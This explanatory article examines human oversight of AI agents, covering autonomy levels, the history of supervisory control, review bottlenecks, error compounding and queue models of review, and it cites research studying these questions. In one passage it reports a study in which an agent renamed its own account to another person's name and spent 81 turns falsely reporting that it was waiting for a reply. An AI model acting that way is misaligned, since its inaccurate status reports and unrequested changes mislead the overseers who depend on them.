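# Designing AI agents to work with people: human oversight and the limits of human review

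## How a person and an AI agent share a task

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a file system. An agent told to "fix this bug" opens files, edits them, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again. It may work for hours before a person sees any result, whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question. Human oversight means monitoring, checking, correcting or stopping an agent's work.

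How much oversight an agent gets depends partly on how its developers built it. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "autonomous agent" for a system that completes tasks in open-ended surroundings without human intervention. It uses "human-agent system" for any framework in which people and agents interact to complete a task. The distinction is less clear than these definitions suggest. The paper's own example of autonomy in software is GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that works with "minimal developer input", so a person is still involved.

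### From request to merged code

Software teams were using pull requests to review one another's work long before AI agents began submitting them too. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a shared program's code that goes to review before the team merges it into the project.

In an invented example, a London company's billing software puts the wrong date on some invoices. A customer in Sydney who buys something early on Tuesday gets an invoice dated Monday, because the program runs on London time. A developer asks an AI agent to fix the bug. From then on, she can act at six points.

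1. She states the goal. "Fix the invoice dates for Australian customers" sounds complete, but it leaves open what should happen to the invoices that have already gone out.
2. She answers questions. The agent may ask whether the date should follow the customer's time zone or the company's. Nothing in the code settles that; the tax rules might.
3. She approves the plan. The agent proposes to change the date function, write some tests and correct 4,000 stored invoices. She strikes out the last step, since the company has already sent those invoices.
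4. She approves actions. Before a command that touches the customer database, the agent pauses for permission.
5. She interrupts. Halfway through she notices that the payroll system uses the same date function, so she stops the run and redirects it.
6. She reviews the result. The agent opens a pull request, and she or a colleague reads the changes, asks for corrections, and either merges the code or turns it down.

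Zou and colleagues sort human feedback by phase: at setup, during the task, and after it. Setup includes the goal, the questions and the plan. Approvals and interruptions happen during the task, and the pull request comes after it. The phase matters because a correction can take more work later on. She can remove the stored invoices from the plan with one line, but if she finds out at review that the agent has already rewritten them, she has to restore the database.

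Three phrases describe how involved a person is in this sequence. With a human in the loop, the agent cannot continue until a person acts, usually by approving something. With a human on the loop, the agent proceeds by default while a person watches and can step in. With no human involvement, the agent proceeds without anyone approving or watching. Debates about weapons use the same vocabulary. A 2012 Human Rights Watch report distinguished weapons that a human must set off, weapons that fire unless a human stops them, and weapons that need no human action.

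People tend to apply these phrases to whole systems, though they fit single decisions better. The invoice agent may read files with nobody watching, edit code while the developer watches, and stop before it writes to the database.

### Autonomy as a design choice

Developers choose that mixture. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The paper distinguishes autonomy from capability, which is how well the agent performs, and from agency, which it defines as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Agency therefore depends heavily on the agent's tools. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it does sums in the background all day without supervision. A very capable agent with a browser and a terminal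 has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

Feng and colleagues' framework has five levels, each named after the user's role. They illustrate the levels with a research report on the economic impact of generative AI. The invoice bug can also illustrate them, with the same model, tools and request at each level.

As an *operator*, the developer does the planning. She finds the date function herself, and the agent suggests a line when she pauses or explains old code when she asks. The agent changes nothing without her acceptance, so she has seen every line of the pull request before it exists.

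As a *collaborator*, she splits the work with the agent. They edit one plan, and she keeps the time-zone rule and gives the agent the tests. Each can see the other's progress. She can rewrite the agent's code directly or take over its half at any time.

When she is a *consultant*, the agent plans and writes the whole fix and asks her about things she knows, such as which date should count and what else depends on the function. She can pause the agent and request changes, but she may not be able to edit the code herself while it works.

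As an *approver*, she hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs her approval for an action. She can list these actions beforehand, such as any write to the customer database. The agent displays its plan but doesn't wait for comments. It would ask a consultant an open question about time zones, but it asks an approver to confirm a choice it has already made.

As an *observer*, she can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch. The agent resolves every question, works around every obstacle and merges its own code. If the team required a person to approve each merge, the arrangement would no longer be at this level.

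| User's role | Control the agent must offer | Systems that Feng and colleagues placed here in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Planning stays with the user; the agent acts on request or after approval | Microsoft Copilot (assistant), ChatGPT Canvas (shared editor) |
| Collaborator | Handover of control in both directions; a shared view of progress | OpenAI Operator (browser agent), Cocoa (research prototype) |
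| Consultant | A way to give feedback richer than yes or no | Gemini Deep Research (report writer), GitHub Copilot's agent (coding) |
| Approver | Approval requests for consequential actions, on conditions the user can set | SWE-agent and Devin (coding), Manus (general tasks) |
| Observer | Emergency off switch | Voyager (plays Minecraft), The AI Scientist (automated research) |

The names of the levels can mislead because Feng and colleagues name them after the person's role. OpenAI's Operator, for example, makes its user a collaborator. An older ladder by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) discusses alongside this one, names the AI's role instead. Its "consultant" is an AI that helps only when a person invokes it, while Feng and colleagues use the word for a person whom a largely self-directed agent asks for advice.

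An agent's autonomy is only partly separate from its capability. Developers can always hold a strong agent to a low level of autonomy, but a high level works for a weak agent only on simple, well-scoped tasks. Feng and colleagues' own proposal for measuring autonomy tends to support this. An evaluator first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks and assigns it the top level if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it falls short, a standby user provides approvals, then consultation, and so on down the levels until the agent passes. This measures how much help the agent needs, which depends largely on its capability.

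An agent's level of autonomy does not determine how risky it is. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money on its own with one that needs a single approval from the user first. The two carry similar risks if the user will simply click yes.

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting organisations' in-house agents by risk, nevertheless uses all five roles and requires stricter controls as autonomy rises. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines its own five levels, based on how people and AI divide authority over the work, and matches them to a scale from 1978.

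### Where the idea came from

The thinking behind that scale goes back at least to *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960), which proposed a division of labour that could still describe many agent products: people set the goals, choose the criteria and evaluate the results, and machines do the routine work in between. Licklider, an American psychologist, had tracked his own working hours in 1957. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. Once the graphs were plotted, he saw at once what they meant. He acknowledged that his data came from only one person.

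He thought this partnership was better than the arrangement in the large control systems of his day, whose designers had aimed at full automation and fallen short. The people who remained in those systems did whatever the machines could not, "more to help than to be helped". He expected the partnership to be temporary, because machines would probably outdo the brain at most things eventually. He guessed that useful symbiosis would last 15 years before then, but said it might be 10 or 500.

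*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. The scale came from work on underwater vehicles whose cameras and mechanical arms a person controls from a distance. At one level, the computer acts only if the person approves, which is called having a human in the loop. At the next, it acts unless the person stops it in time, which is called having a human on the loop. A student at the same MIT laboratory was building a system of this sort. Its operator could record one short program to unscrew a nut and another to drop the nut in a box, start both with one button, and take back control of the arm at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

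Within a few years, the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the drawback, a growing class of jobs that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) warned that automation changes human activity rather than just replacing it. It also extended the single ladder of automation levels to four kinds of work: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. The invoice agent fits this model, with nearly full automation when it reads files and much less when it writes to the database.

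In the 1990s, some interface researchers wanted software agents that would act for users, and others wanted better tools that would let users act for themselves. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) offered twelve principles for combining the two approaches, so that either the person or the software could take the initiative. Horvitz's test system, LookOut, analysed an email when its user opened it and estimated the probability that the user wanted to arrange a meeting. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, whichever had the best expected value for the user. When LookOut could not determine the day, it displayed the whole week, because Horvitz preferred an uncertain system to do less and do it correctly.

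### Evaluation bandwidth

A person can judge a finished graph, a nut in a box or a calendar entry in seconds. Reviewing a pull request that changes thirty files takes much longer, and agents can produce pull requests like that all day. Evaluation bandwidth is the amount of agent output that the available people can judge properly in a given time.

Suppose three developers can each spare two hours a day for review, and a careful review takes half an hour. The team can then carefully review twelve pull requests a day. If its agents open forty, the other twenty-eight must wait or be approved after only a glance. Faster agents would open more pull requests without increasing the number the team can carefully review.

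Licklider had already written of a "speed mismatch" between people and computers. He wanted many people to share each machine, because a large computer in 1960 was too fast and too expensive for one person to use alone. Today one person divides their attention among several agents. Martin Monperrus, a software researcher, roughly estimates that a competent developer writes a few hundred carefully considered lines of code a day, while a language model generates as many in seconds. He also estimates that a careful reader needs a few hours to evaluate one research paper, while an AI drafts fifty. At three hours each, those fifty would take one reader about four working weeks. He concludes that people must not be the ones who check what AI produces.

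A reviewer does not always have to keep pace with the producer, however, because some results are far easier to check than to make. A test that issues an invoice at eight in the morning, Sydney time, quickly shows whether the date is right. Somebody still has to read the other twenty-nine files, because the test cannot show whether they needed changing.

The shortage appeared only once agents could produce long pieces of work worth reviewing. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents can replace human reviewers, traces the change on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects. GPT-4 with a retrieval tool resolved about 1.7% of the issues, and SWE-agent later resolved about 12.5%. The best systems passed 50% by late 2024 and 70% by late 2025. These figures are not directly comparable, because the 2024 result is for a vetted subset, SWE-bench Verified.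 OpenAI said in February 2026 that this subset was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. The improvement is still large even if the later scores are heavily discounted.

It is less clear how many people feel this burden. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of coding-agent use, collected 67 substantive answers about what had taken up respondents' time. Only 18% of them, about a dozen, mentioned verifying output, though some of those said it could take more time than the agent saved. Another 49% described wrong, plausible-but-wrong or low-quality output. Finding the error in a plausible answer takes some checking, so the 18% figure probably understates the burden. However, 51% of the technical users said agents had lowered their cognitive load, while 31% said agents had raised it. Better numbers are scarce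 because, as Zou and colleagues complain, evaluations of human-agent systems focus on the agent's accuracy and often leave out the burden on the person, including the time it takes to give feedback.

The choice of role decides when that burden falls. An operator reads the invoice fix line by line as it is written, while an approver may have to review all thirty files at the end, having made almost none of the decisions in them. An approver may then accept work without reading it. Lindberg writes in *the abstraction dial* that he did this with agents' work because there was too much to read, and then moved on to other tasks. He says there had been a human in the loop in principle, but he could not practically have validated the whole output.

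## The arguments for collaborative agents and for autonomous ones

Each time the invoice developer answers a question or approves a command, she spends time and the agent often waits. Supporters of collaboration have to show that her involvement is worth the time and delay. Two position papers from 2025 argue that human involvement is worth it, but they disagree about how long it should last.

Zou and colleagues call full autonomy premature because current agents invent facts, misread vague instructions and leave nobody clearly responsible for harm. Better agents would remove much of that objection. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues want a permanent limit. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), they say they think people should keep some control even over an artificial general intelligence.

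Mitchell and colleagues rank systems by how much the language model controls what a program does. At the lowest of their five levels, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next three levels, the model first picks between branches, then also chooses tools, then also decides whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code "beyond predefined constraints", and this is the only level they want developers to avoid. They collected claims about agents from research, marketing and news, sorted them under 14 values such as privacy and efficiency, and considered how greater autonomy affects each value. They concluded that risks to people grow as people cede control, and that full autonomy has no clear benefit.

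Their analysis covers foreseeable harms but doesn't measure how often they happen. It also lists benefits that grow with autonomy, since a more autonomous agent needs less guidance and can save more time if it is accurate. They find no clear benefit at the highest level of autonomy only by assuming that a semi-autonomous agent can provide nearly all the same help. Much also depends on what counts as "constraints", because coding agents routinely write and run new code. An agent in a sealed test environment stays within set limits, while an agent with the company's passwords may not.

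### What instructions leave out

People leave things out of their instructions. "Fix the invoice dates", for example, left out the stored invoices. Agents can't always guess what is missing, but a person can often supply it in one sentence, so Zou and colleagues conclude that an agent should ask instead of acting on a guess.

However, an agent can find many missing facts in the code or the company's documents without interrupting anyone. If the developer knows what she wants and can turn it into a test, she can also write the test before the run starts and let the agent work until the code passes. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) defends this way of working but advises against it when the goal is a matter of taste or when nobody yet knows which direction a new project should take. A test written in advance also can't cover what she hasn't thought of, such as the payroll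 system, which she remembered only halfway through the run.

### How errors compound

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, a task takes 100 steps, and a single wrong step ruins it. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The agent's chance of completing a task falls below one half at 69 steps. To complete nine such tasks in ten, it would have to get about 99.9% of its steps right. On this argument, a person who corrects mistakes along the way keeps a single mistake from ruining all the later steps.

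Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied similar reasoning to time. If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute's worth of human work, its success rate has a half-life, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Under this model, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time would be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that they were a quarter to a sixth as long, using data from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

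Both calculations leave out the agent's ability to correct its own errors. If the agent in the first example corrected half its errors, its chance of success would rise from 37% to 61%. If it corrected nine in ten, the chance would be 90%. In the *ReflectPO* (2026) experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small language model, later recovered from only about 19% of its wrong steps, a rate that would raise the 37% to 44%. Larger models may well do better. Kwa and colleagues noticed in 2025 that a newer model adapted to its mistakes where an older one repeated them. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that models correcting their reasoning without outside feedback don't reliably improve it and sometimes make it worse. Failing tests provide such feedback in programming, so agents have an advantage there that they lack in work without tests.

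The steps aren't independent either. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a small early mistake, such as a missing filter in a database query, can spread because the agent relies on the faulty result in later steps. The finished work may be internally consistent but wrong. Errors can also cluster in a few hard tasks, which makes the simple calculation too pessimistic. Suppose the agent makes no errors on nine tasks in ten and gets 90% of the steps right on the tenth. It still gets 99% of steps right on average, but it completes about 90% of its 100-step tasks.

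This clustering makes it hard to learn how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. Ord has since dropped the assumption that the risk is constant and concluded that it falls as the task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the success rates behind this conclusion fit a falling, constant or rising risk equally well, because they mix easy and hard tasks. Zhao then compared repeated runs of the same tasks. In METR's older data, the results for five leading models were evidence against a falling risk, but only under assumptions that the data cannot verify. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained its figures for how long the tasks take humans.

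The 37% is therefore a baseline, and real agents may do much better or worse. It also matters whether anyone could have caught the errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it.

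Wang and colleagues also describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A person who glanced at the chat could have ended this quickly.

The sample included only failed runs, so the 72% doesn't show how often agents notice their errors and recover. The authors also found that an independent judge reading the ignored evidence could have caught most of the failures, and that judge could be another model. The compounding argument therefore supports checking agents' work, but it doesn't show that a person should do the checking.

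### Irreversible actions and accountability

Restarting that agent would not have changed the account's name back. Some actions have effects outside the agent's own workspace, and a few are permanent. The agent should stop and ask if a person would recognise the bad action in time and the damage would be far worse than the delay. Mitchell and colleagues give an extreme case from 1980, when computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. A developer approving an agent's command may not have a second source of information to check.

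This argument justifies a pause before a few actions and leaves the agent free to do everything else. Developers can also make some actions reversible, for example by letting the agent work on a copy of the database. But dangerous actions are difficult to list in advance because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, steps that look safe individually can combine to cause harm. For example, an edit to a date function may look harmless but can cause payroll errors if the payroll system uses the same function.

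Even if no check could prevent every error, someone would have to answer for the damage. Zou and colleagues note that the law does not hold agents accountable, and that after an accident it can be hard to say whether the developer or the organisation using the agent is responsible. They argue that when a person supervises the agent, the law can often hold that person responsible.

Making a supervisor accountable settles who takes the blame, but it doesn't ensure that the supervisor could have prevented the harm. A company can also accept responsibility for an agent's work without having an employee approve each step. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer doesn't make oversight reliable. They note that the EU's AI Act requires that people can interpret a system's output, override it and guard against relying on it too much.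 But they complain that such rules barely address whether a person can realistically do all this at every decision. Accountability is a good reason to involve a person only if that person has the time, information and power to stop the agent.

### The case for letting agents run

The simplest argument for autonomy is that waiting for approval delays work. If the invoice agent needs approval at seven in the evening and the developer returns at nine the next morning, a one-minute decision holds up the work for fourteen hours. Her time also costs money, and the company needs more of it for every agent it adds. Zou and colleagues themselves list round-the-clock operation and easy scaling among the attractions of autonomous agents.

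Competition adds to the pressure on companies to choose autonomous agents. A company that waits for human approvals may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, so it may drop the approvals even if its managers think they are worth having. This doesn't show that the approvals were useless, and the same pressure could equally be a reason to require them of every competitor.

Some programmers have already stopped directing their agents step by step. Macedo describes a practice that spread in June 2026, in which a person writes a "loop" and hands it to the agent. The loop specifies what starts the work, the goal, how to check the result, when to stop, and where to keep notes between rounds. In one example, the goal is to write tests that cover all of a program's code. Each round, the agent picks the file with the least coverage, adds one test, confirms that the test catches a bug, and keeps the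 change only if nothing else has broken. It stops when coverage is complete, after two rounds without progress, or after a maximum number of rounds.

Macedo classified 50 loops from a public catalogue. Seventy per cent relied mainly on automatic checks, such as tests or fixed rules, 22% relied mainly on a model's judgement, and only one loop relied mainly on a person. But 18 of the loops (36%) included a human approval, usually before an action that was destructive, involved money, changed a live system or affected someone outside. So even people who want agents to run alone often keep a person at the steps that are hardest to undo. A person also started the work in 78% of the loops.

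These figures describe one catalogue, which is not a random sample, and Macedo alone did the classifying. He did not run the loops, so he can't say whether they produce good work or what they cost. He thinks a loop automates the typing but leaves the judgement to a person, and that the job of reviewing the agent's output "only grows".

Collaboration is harder to defend when agents are better at the job than their supervisors. When such an agent and its supervisor disagree, the supervisor is wrong more often than the agent, so her corrections could make the work worse. Mitchell and colleagues mention a version of this argument, in which powerful AI would offset human error and irrationality, but they reply only that people should keep control anyway. Supporters of collaboration can also reply that people and agents know different things, so together they should do better than either would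 alone, a claim that experiments can test.

### Whether people improve the result

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The gain over people alone was 0.64 in Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores.

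| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks (choosing among fixed options) | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks (producing open-ended content) | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

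For example, in one of these experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and people with the AI's advice with 69%. In another task from the same experiment, classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. If so, human review would help least where the agent is strongest, which supports the case for autonomy.

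The experiments looked more like people approving an AI's suggestions than like people and AI working together. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance. They showed a small gain, which could have been due to chance. The positive result for creation tasks could also have been due to chance, though the difference between creation and decision tasks was statistically significant.

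Most of these systems were not generative AI, so the results might not have held for newer tools. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find 420 papers and extract the numbers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (0.53) and worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). The second comparison rests on only 171 of the 1,955 measurements, because few experiments had tested the AI by itself. Without the outlying experiments, the loss shrinks to 0.20. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, though those experiments may have differed in other ways. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

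Both meta-analyses measure performance on a task, but people who favour oversight often want it for other reasons, such as preventing rare disasters. A reviewer who spoils three good decisions in every hundred but stops the agent from deleting a customer database may be well worth having, even though she lowers average accuracy. The meta-analyses therefore undermine the claim that adding a person usually improves the work, but they don't test whether a person can prevent such a disaster.

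### A competition between people and agents

Experiments with chatbots and image classifiers may also reveal little about agents that run for hours. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied a contest in which teams had 24 hours to break into deliberately vulnerable systems and find hidden strings of text, called flags. The organisers wrote 17 new challenges, so no published solutions existed. Of the 95 contestants, 41 joined the study and received an AI assistant. The researchers separately ran four autonomous agents, each with three models, on the same challenges.

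The best of these twelve combinations scored 4,900 points out of 7,700, which would have put it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost $95 in computing. Tang and colleagues blame much of the gap on how people used the assistant. Most participants said beforehand that they wanted to understand a command before running it, but they typically sent back the command's output 23 seconds after the assistant suggested it, and they rejected fewer than 1% of the assistant's suggestions. The challenges' author, who reviewed some of the conversations, thought that these users were mostly passing text between the AI and the computer. Participants with little expertise sometimes pursued a wrong approach for a long time because they had not given the assistant facts it needed.

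High-scoring players contributed by telling the assistant what they suspected and which results mattered, for example that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose. People also did better than agents at reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original code. Their success rate there was about ten percentage points higher, though the agents did better in the other categories. Tang and colleagues recommend letting an agent do most of the work while a person occasionally steers it and checks the results. The contest didn't test that arrangement, because the researchers ran the autonomous agents separately from the teams.

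The comparison favours the agents in some ways. Most of the participants were undergraduates, each agent had up to three attempts at a challenge, and the second-place result came from the best of twelve combinations. Most of the reasons for involving a person were also absent, because the goal was completely clear, a flag was either right or wrong, and a failed attempt harmed nobody. By contrast, the invoice developer has to decide what the company owes its Australian customers, and she can't find out by submitting a guess.

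### A bottleneck or a formality

Suppose the company requires the developer to approve every command anyway, and the agent issues 300 in a day. If she spends a minute on each, approving them takes five hours, during which the agent waits. At five seconds each, she finishes in 25 minutes but checks very little, and the company can still say that a human was in the loop.

A low rejection rate wouldn't show whether people were reviewing carefully, because a careful reviewer of an excellent agent also rejects very little. People who approve one request after another tend to stop reading closely, which researchers call approval fatigue. Some expect users to adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues (2026) reply that a search engine gives people results to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way.

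## How much agent work a person can check

The more time the developer spends approving commands, the less she has for reviewing the finished work. A few simple models illustrate what happens when that work arrives faster than a person can judge it. They use round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple, and real teams will differ.

### A queue of changes

Suppose one reviewer can handle five changes a day on average and the agents submit four. She has time to spare, so it might seem that nothing would wait for long. But changes arrive at random, and some take much longer to review than others. If seven arrive on Monday she falls behind, and she could not have used a quiet Friday to review them in advance. In the simplest standard queue model, with random arrivals, random review times and one reviewer, the average time in days from submission to decision is:

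1 / (changes she can review per day − changes that arrive per day)

With four arrivals a day, this is 1/(5 − 4) = 1 day, though the review itself takes only a fifth of a day. With 4.5 arrivals it is two days, and with 4.9 it is ten. Near full capacity, a small increase in work greatly increases the wait because she has almost no spare time to catch up.

If eight changes arrive each day and a reviewer can check five, the backlog grows by three a day. After 20 working days, 60 changes are waiting, and a new one will wait about 12 working days for its turn.

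A second reviewer who works at the same speed and shares the queue would cut the turnaround to just over half a day. That solves the problem only until the agents' output grows again. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which proposes a cap on the time an institution spends reviewing AI output, proves that if demand for review keeps growing at a steady rate and capacity stays fixed, the backlog stays bounded only if the share of work that gets reviewed falls towards zero. For example, if demand doubles every year, a team with just enough capacity to review everything now will be able to review only an eighth of the work in three years. Hiring can slow this decline, but at the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

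A company can also change how much work it sends to reviewers. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, models the cases that agents must refer to a person as a queue. A stricter rule about what to refer sends more cases to the same people, so a company should decide on the rule and the number of reviewers together. If cases arrive faster than people can handle them, the framework's options include adding staff and refusing the action by default. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When work exceeds that limit, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

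The average review time isn't enough to predict how long work will wait, because an occasional long job delays everything behind it. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) give the example of a task that takes a person about an hour by hand. With AI, the person spends half an hour checking a draft, but misses an error in 15% of drafts and later needs over two hours to fix it. The average time per task still falls to 51 minutes.

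AI shortens the wait only when the team is busy. When one task arrives every two hours on average, the formula gives a wait of about 42 minutes with AI and 33 without it. At nine tasks every ten hours, the wait is about three hours with AI and five without it. The comparison assumes the same number of tasks with and without AI, which probably makes AI look better than it would in practice, since drafts that are easy to produce tend to bring in more work.

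### The cost of reviewing faster

A reviewer who has fallen behind can spend less time on each change. Suppose her chance of finding a defect after t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/20). She would find 39% of defects in 10 minutes, 63% in 20 and 78% in 30, so each extra minute helps less than the one before. Suppose also that one change in ten has a defect and that she has 300 minutes a day for review.

| Changes per day | Minutes for each | Chance of missing a defect | Defects let through per day |
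|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 22% | 0.22 |
| 20 | 15 | 47% | 0.94 |
| 40 | 7.5 | 69% | 2.75 |

Going from ten changes a day to twenty lets through more than four times as many defects, because twice as many arrive and the reviewer is about twice as likely to miss each one. The team also gets 18 sound changes a day instead of nine, so the increase may be worthwhile if the typical defect is a misaligned button, but much less so if it is a wrong payslip.

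She could also divide her time unequally. Suppose ten of the twenty changes each have a 19% chance of a defect and the other ten each have a 1% chance. If she spends all 300 minutes on the risky ten, about 0.52 defects get through each day, compared with 0.94 if she gives every change 15 minutes. But she has to know which changes are risky before she reads them closely, and the edit to the invoice date function would probably have looked safe.

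Bartolucci and Vivo work out what a reviewer should do when each minute of checking also delays everyone else in the queue. She should skip any draft whose apparent chance of error is below some threshold, and the threshold rises as the queue gets more congested. In one of their numerical examples, risky drafts become more common and the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%, so she would no longer check a draft with a 20% chance of error. In this model, she checks less even though there are more errors to find because checking now causes too much delay, not because she is lazy or trusts the drafts too much.

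Their detection curve has the same shape as the one above, but it allows for errors that no amount of review will catch. If nothing in the pull request mentions payroll, a reviewer who doesn't know that payroll uses the date function can read the code all afternoon without finding the problem. The simpler curve overestimates how many of these errors she will catch. It also doesn't account for her reading less well in the fifth hour than in the first.

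### The limit on total speed

Suppose a job takes ten hours, of which review takes four. If an agent does the other six hours of work five times faster, that part takes 1.2 hours and the whole job takes 5.2, which is about 1.9 times faster. Even if the agent did its part instantly, the review would still take four hours, so the job could be at most 2.5 times faster. This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up.

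Once writing is this fast, speeding it up further achieves little. Making the agent ten times faster than a person instead of five raises the gain from 1.9 to only 2.2, whereas halving the review time raises it to 3.1. Companies may still spend their money on the writing. According to *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), they often budget for AI licences before they budget for checking the results, which the paper compares to buying more factory machines without adding inspectors.

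Running several agents at once doesn't remove the limit either. In a 40-hour week, a developer who did everything herself would finish four of these jobs. If agents did everything except the review, she could finish ten, which is again 2.5 times as many.

The calculation assumes that review takes as long as it did before. But a developer who didn't write the code has to work out what it does, so review may take longer. If it takes six hours instead of four, writing the code five times faster speeds up the whole task by a factor of 1.4 instead of 1.9. If it takes almost nine, no time is saved.

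Even perfect automatic review would leave some work for people, because somebody has to decide what the agent should produce. For example, someone has to decide that an invoice should use Sydney time before a test can confirm that it does. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that for routine work, such as a standard bug fix with good tests, human effort can stay roughly constant as the job grows. For work with new elements, human effort grows in proportion to the job, and automatic checks only slow that growth.

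### How many agents one person can supervise

Researchers who study robots faced a similar problem two decades ago. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), defined fan-out as the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once:

fan-out = (unattended time + attention time) / attention time

Unattended time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably while its operator ignores it. Attention time is how long the operator then needs to get it going again. If a coding agent can work alone for 45 minutes and then needs five minutes of a developer's time, it takes up five of every 50 minutes, so she can supervise ten agents. If it needs 15 minutes, she can supervise only four.

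A higher fan-out doesn't necessarily mean more finished work. If each request takes the developer five minutes, she can handle at most 12 an hour, whether they come from ten agents that each work alone for 45 minutes or from four that each work alone for 15. Longer unattended runs increase her output only if the agents get more done in each run, and then she may also have more to check after each one.

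Olsen and Wood tested the idea in *Fan-out* (2004) with simulated robots searching mazes. Eight people raced for cash prizes, each with 18 robots available. On average, each person kept about 1.5 robots moving when the robots stopped at every obstacle, 2.9 when they could bounce off obstacles, and 5.1 when they could plan a short way ahead. In mazes with fewer obstacles, the average for planning robots rose to 9.1.

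Faster robots reduced fan-out, the number of robots one person can control at once, because they reached the next obstacle sooner. Doubling the speed of the simplest robots cut fan-out from 2.5 to 1.2. A coding agent that became faster without becoming more capable would also need its supervisor more often.

At first, Olsen and Wood measured unattended time by leaving a robot alone until it stopped. This overestimated how long people left it alone in practice, because they stepped in early when they saw a dead end ahead or didn't trust it to get around a small obstacle. The longest task an agent can complete by itself is therefore a poor guide to how long its supervisor will leave it alone.

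The formula also assumes that attention time stays the same however many robots the operator runs. But she has to choose which robot to help and remember what it was doing before she can plan its next move and give it instructions. Olsen and Goodrich thought that regaining this context was probably the biggest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots became. If the developer needs five minutes to remember what an agent was doing before she can give it five minutes of useful attention, her fan-out drops from 10 to 5.5. Remembering may also take longer as the number of agents grows. When Olsen and Wood slowed the robots down so that people ran 4.4 at once instead of 1.6, their measure of the effort spent on each robot rose by nearly 40%.

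Agents may also need help at the same time. Ten agents fit the developer's schedule exactly only if their requests never overlap. If the unattended and attention times vary at random around the same averages, then in a standard queue model each agent waits about ten minutes for its five minutes of attention. The developer would be busy only 83% of the time, because requests would sometimes overlap and leave gaps when no agent needs her.

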